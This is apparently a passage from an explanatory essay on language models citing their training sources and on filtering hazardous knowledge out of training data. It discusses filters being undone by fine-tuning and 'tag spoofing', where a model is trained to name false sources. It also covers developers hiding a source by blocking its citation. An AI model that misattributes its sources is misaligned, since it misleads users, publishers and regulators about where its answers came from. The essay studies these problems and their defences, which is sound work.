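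Suppose 50 documents contain a piece of hazardous information, and any one of them is enough for a model to learn it. A method that has a 95 per cent chance of finding each document has only about an 8 per cent chance of finding them all. At 99 per cent, the chance is still only about 60 per cent. A self-citation usually names one document, and if only that document were removed, a model could probably still learn the information from the others.

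Researchers who filter training data therefore accept removing many harmless documents. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, with and without text related to the misuse of biology. Their strongest filter removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list, or 8.4 per cent of the documents in the main stage of training. They deliberately removed more than necessary so that less of the relevant text would get through.

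They then tested the models on harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse than the unfiltered one, and no better than chance on one version of the test, but they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. They also tried to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this for more than ten times as long as models with safeguards added after training. But filtering did not stop the models from using hazardous information in the prompt, so a model with web search would need other protection.

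In one experiment, O'Brien and colleagues wrote documents containing false information about the same subjects, hoping that training on them would further suppress the knowledge. Fine-tuning the filtered models on these documents often raised their scores instead. The researchers suspect that the documents made the models familiar enough with biology to exploit clues in the test questions. If so, a document with false claims can still help a model answer correctly, and a developer who removed only documents that support the correct answers would miss it.

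Developers also have to decide how much text to remove at a time. Mo and colleagues tag whole datasets because developers usually inspect, reduce or remove data at that level. For hazardous knowledge, a dataset tag has an advantage over a document title. If 40 of the 50 hazardous documents are in one dataset, developers can find all 40 from a single correct tag. But the model could still learn from the other ten, and a tag for a general collection of web pages would hardly narrow the search. Mo and colleagues also got good results with narrower tags, including one for each of 199 invented authors, but they leave open whether the method would work for millions of overlapping sources.

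Developers can also block a dataset in these models without retraining, by putting the dataset's tag in the prompt. The model then refuses nearly all questions related to that dataset and answers nearly all others. This allows a quick response to a newly discovered problem, but the knowledge remains in the parameters. In experiments by O'Brien and colleagues, fine-tuning restored hidden knowledge much faster than it taught knowledge the model had never learned.

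Removing individual tokens from training data can work better than removing whole documents. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried both methods to keep medical knowledge, again a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge, out of models with up to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model would need about one thirtieth of the computation to predict medical text as well as a document-filtered model, and less than one seven-thousandth to predict it as well as a token-filtered model. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also did less damage to knowledge of general biology.

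Rathi and Radford explain that models can learn from short passages in documents about something else. For example, GPT-2's developers trained it on English documents, but it learned some basic French because a few of those documents contained French phrases. A filter that works on whole documents has to either keep such a passage or remove the rest of the document with it. A document title or dataset tag wouldn't identify the passage either.

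A less accurate filter can still be effective if the developer sets it to remove more harmless text along with the hazardous text and trains the model with enough computation. *DETER* (2026) compares filtering with using the hazardous text during training to make the subject harder for the model to learn later.

The filters in these experiments judge a text by its content. If a filtered model still answers a hazardous question after training, a title it cites as its source might lead the developer to a page that the filter missed, and from there to similar pages. The developer would then have to improve the filter and retrain the model.

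### False tags and selective reports

Mo and colleagues warn of "tag spoofing", in which someone deliberately trains a model to report the wrong sources. This would not be difficult, because they could write training text like the card index in the earlier thought experiment. For example, they could train a model to attach a respected medical journal's tag to advice from an online forum. The advice itself might not change, so a test that looked only at the model's answers would not detect the deception.

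A developer could also hide a source, such as a pirated book, by leaving it off the list of titles the model can cite, without teaching the model any false tags. The model will then cite another title, which may well support the answer. The developer has a motive to do this whenever a true citation could lead to a lawsuit, a fee or bad publicity. Models often name the wrong source by accident, so it would be hard to prove that an omission was deliberate.

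Omitting a source is sometimes justified. Shaier and colleagues point out that training data may contain private information, such as patient records, and that a model could reveal it by citing the document. A developer can protect patients by blocking such citations, but outsiders can't easily tell whether citations were blocked for that reason or to hide the use of a pirated book.

Developers can be evasive in written summaries too. In its Phi-4 document, Microsoft responded to a question about its use of public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information. Blankvoort and colleagues noticed that this did not answer the question, and a regulator could ask again. When a model cites one book instead of another, the citation looks like an answer, so readers have no similar gap to notice.

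Publishers could protect themselves with tests that don't depend on whether the model names its sources correctly. A publisher could put a few invented details in its own pages, much as some mapmakers add streets that don't exist, and later ask the model about them with web search turned off. If the model gives details that it could not have guessed, the developer must have trained it on those pages or on something derived from them.

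### A cheap first lead

The best argument for self-citations is that a model can add a title to an answer in a few more tokens, which takes far less computation than an influence estimate or a new training run. The training data for one OLMo model contains about 3.2 billion documents. If even one citation in ten leads to a document that taught the model the fact, a reader would need to check only about ten documents on average to find one. Where the data is open, keyword search is also quick and may give better leads, so the argument is strongest for models whose data is secret.

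An investigator could follow up a self-citation like this:

1. Ask the question several times in different words, and collect the titles that the model names.
2. Find each work and check that it gives the answer.
3. Use an index of the training data to find out whether the work was in it, or ask the developer.
4. Search the data for other documents that could have taught the model the answer, including copies and paraphrases.
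5. If the decision is important enough, retrain a small model without the whole group.

How thoroughly a citation needs to be checked depends on the purpose. A reader who only wants to confirm the date can stop after opening the town history. The book's publisher can stop once the developer's records show that the book was in the training data. A developer who wants to remove hazardous knowledge has to complete every check and can't rely on the cited titles alone. Checking a citation can rule out a wrong source, but it can't reveal a source that the model didn't cite and the search didn't find.

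Even a doubtful lead gives an outsider a specific question to ask the developer. A developer can answer a general question about its sources in general terms, but a question about whether it trained on a particular edition of the town history is harder to answer vaguely. The lead may be false, as Bard's statement about Gmail apparently was, so it isn't enough reason to accuse the developer.
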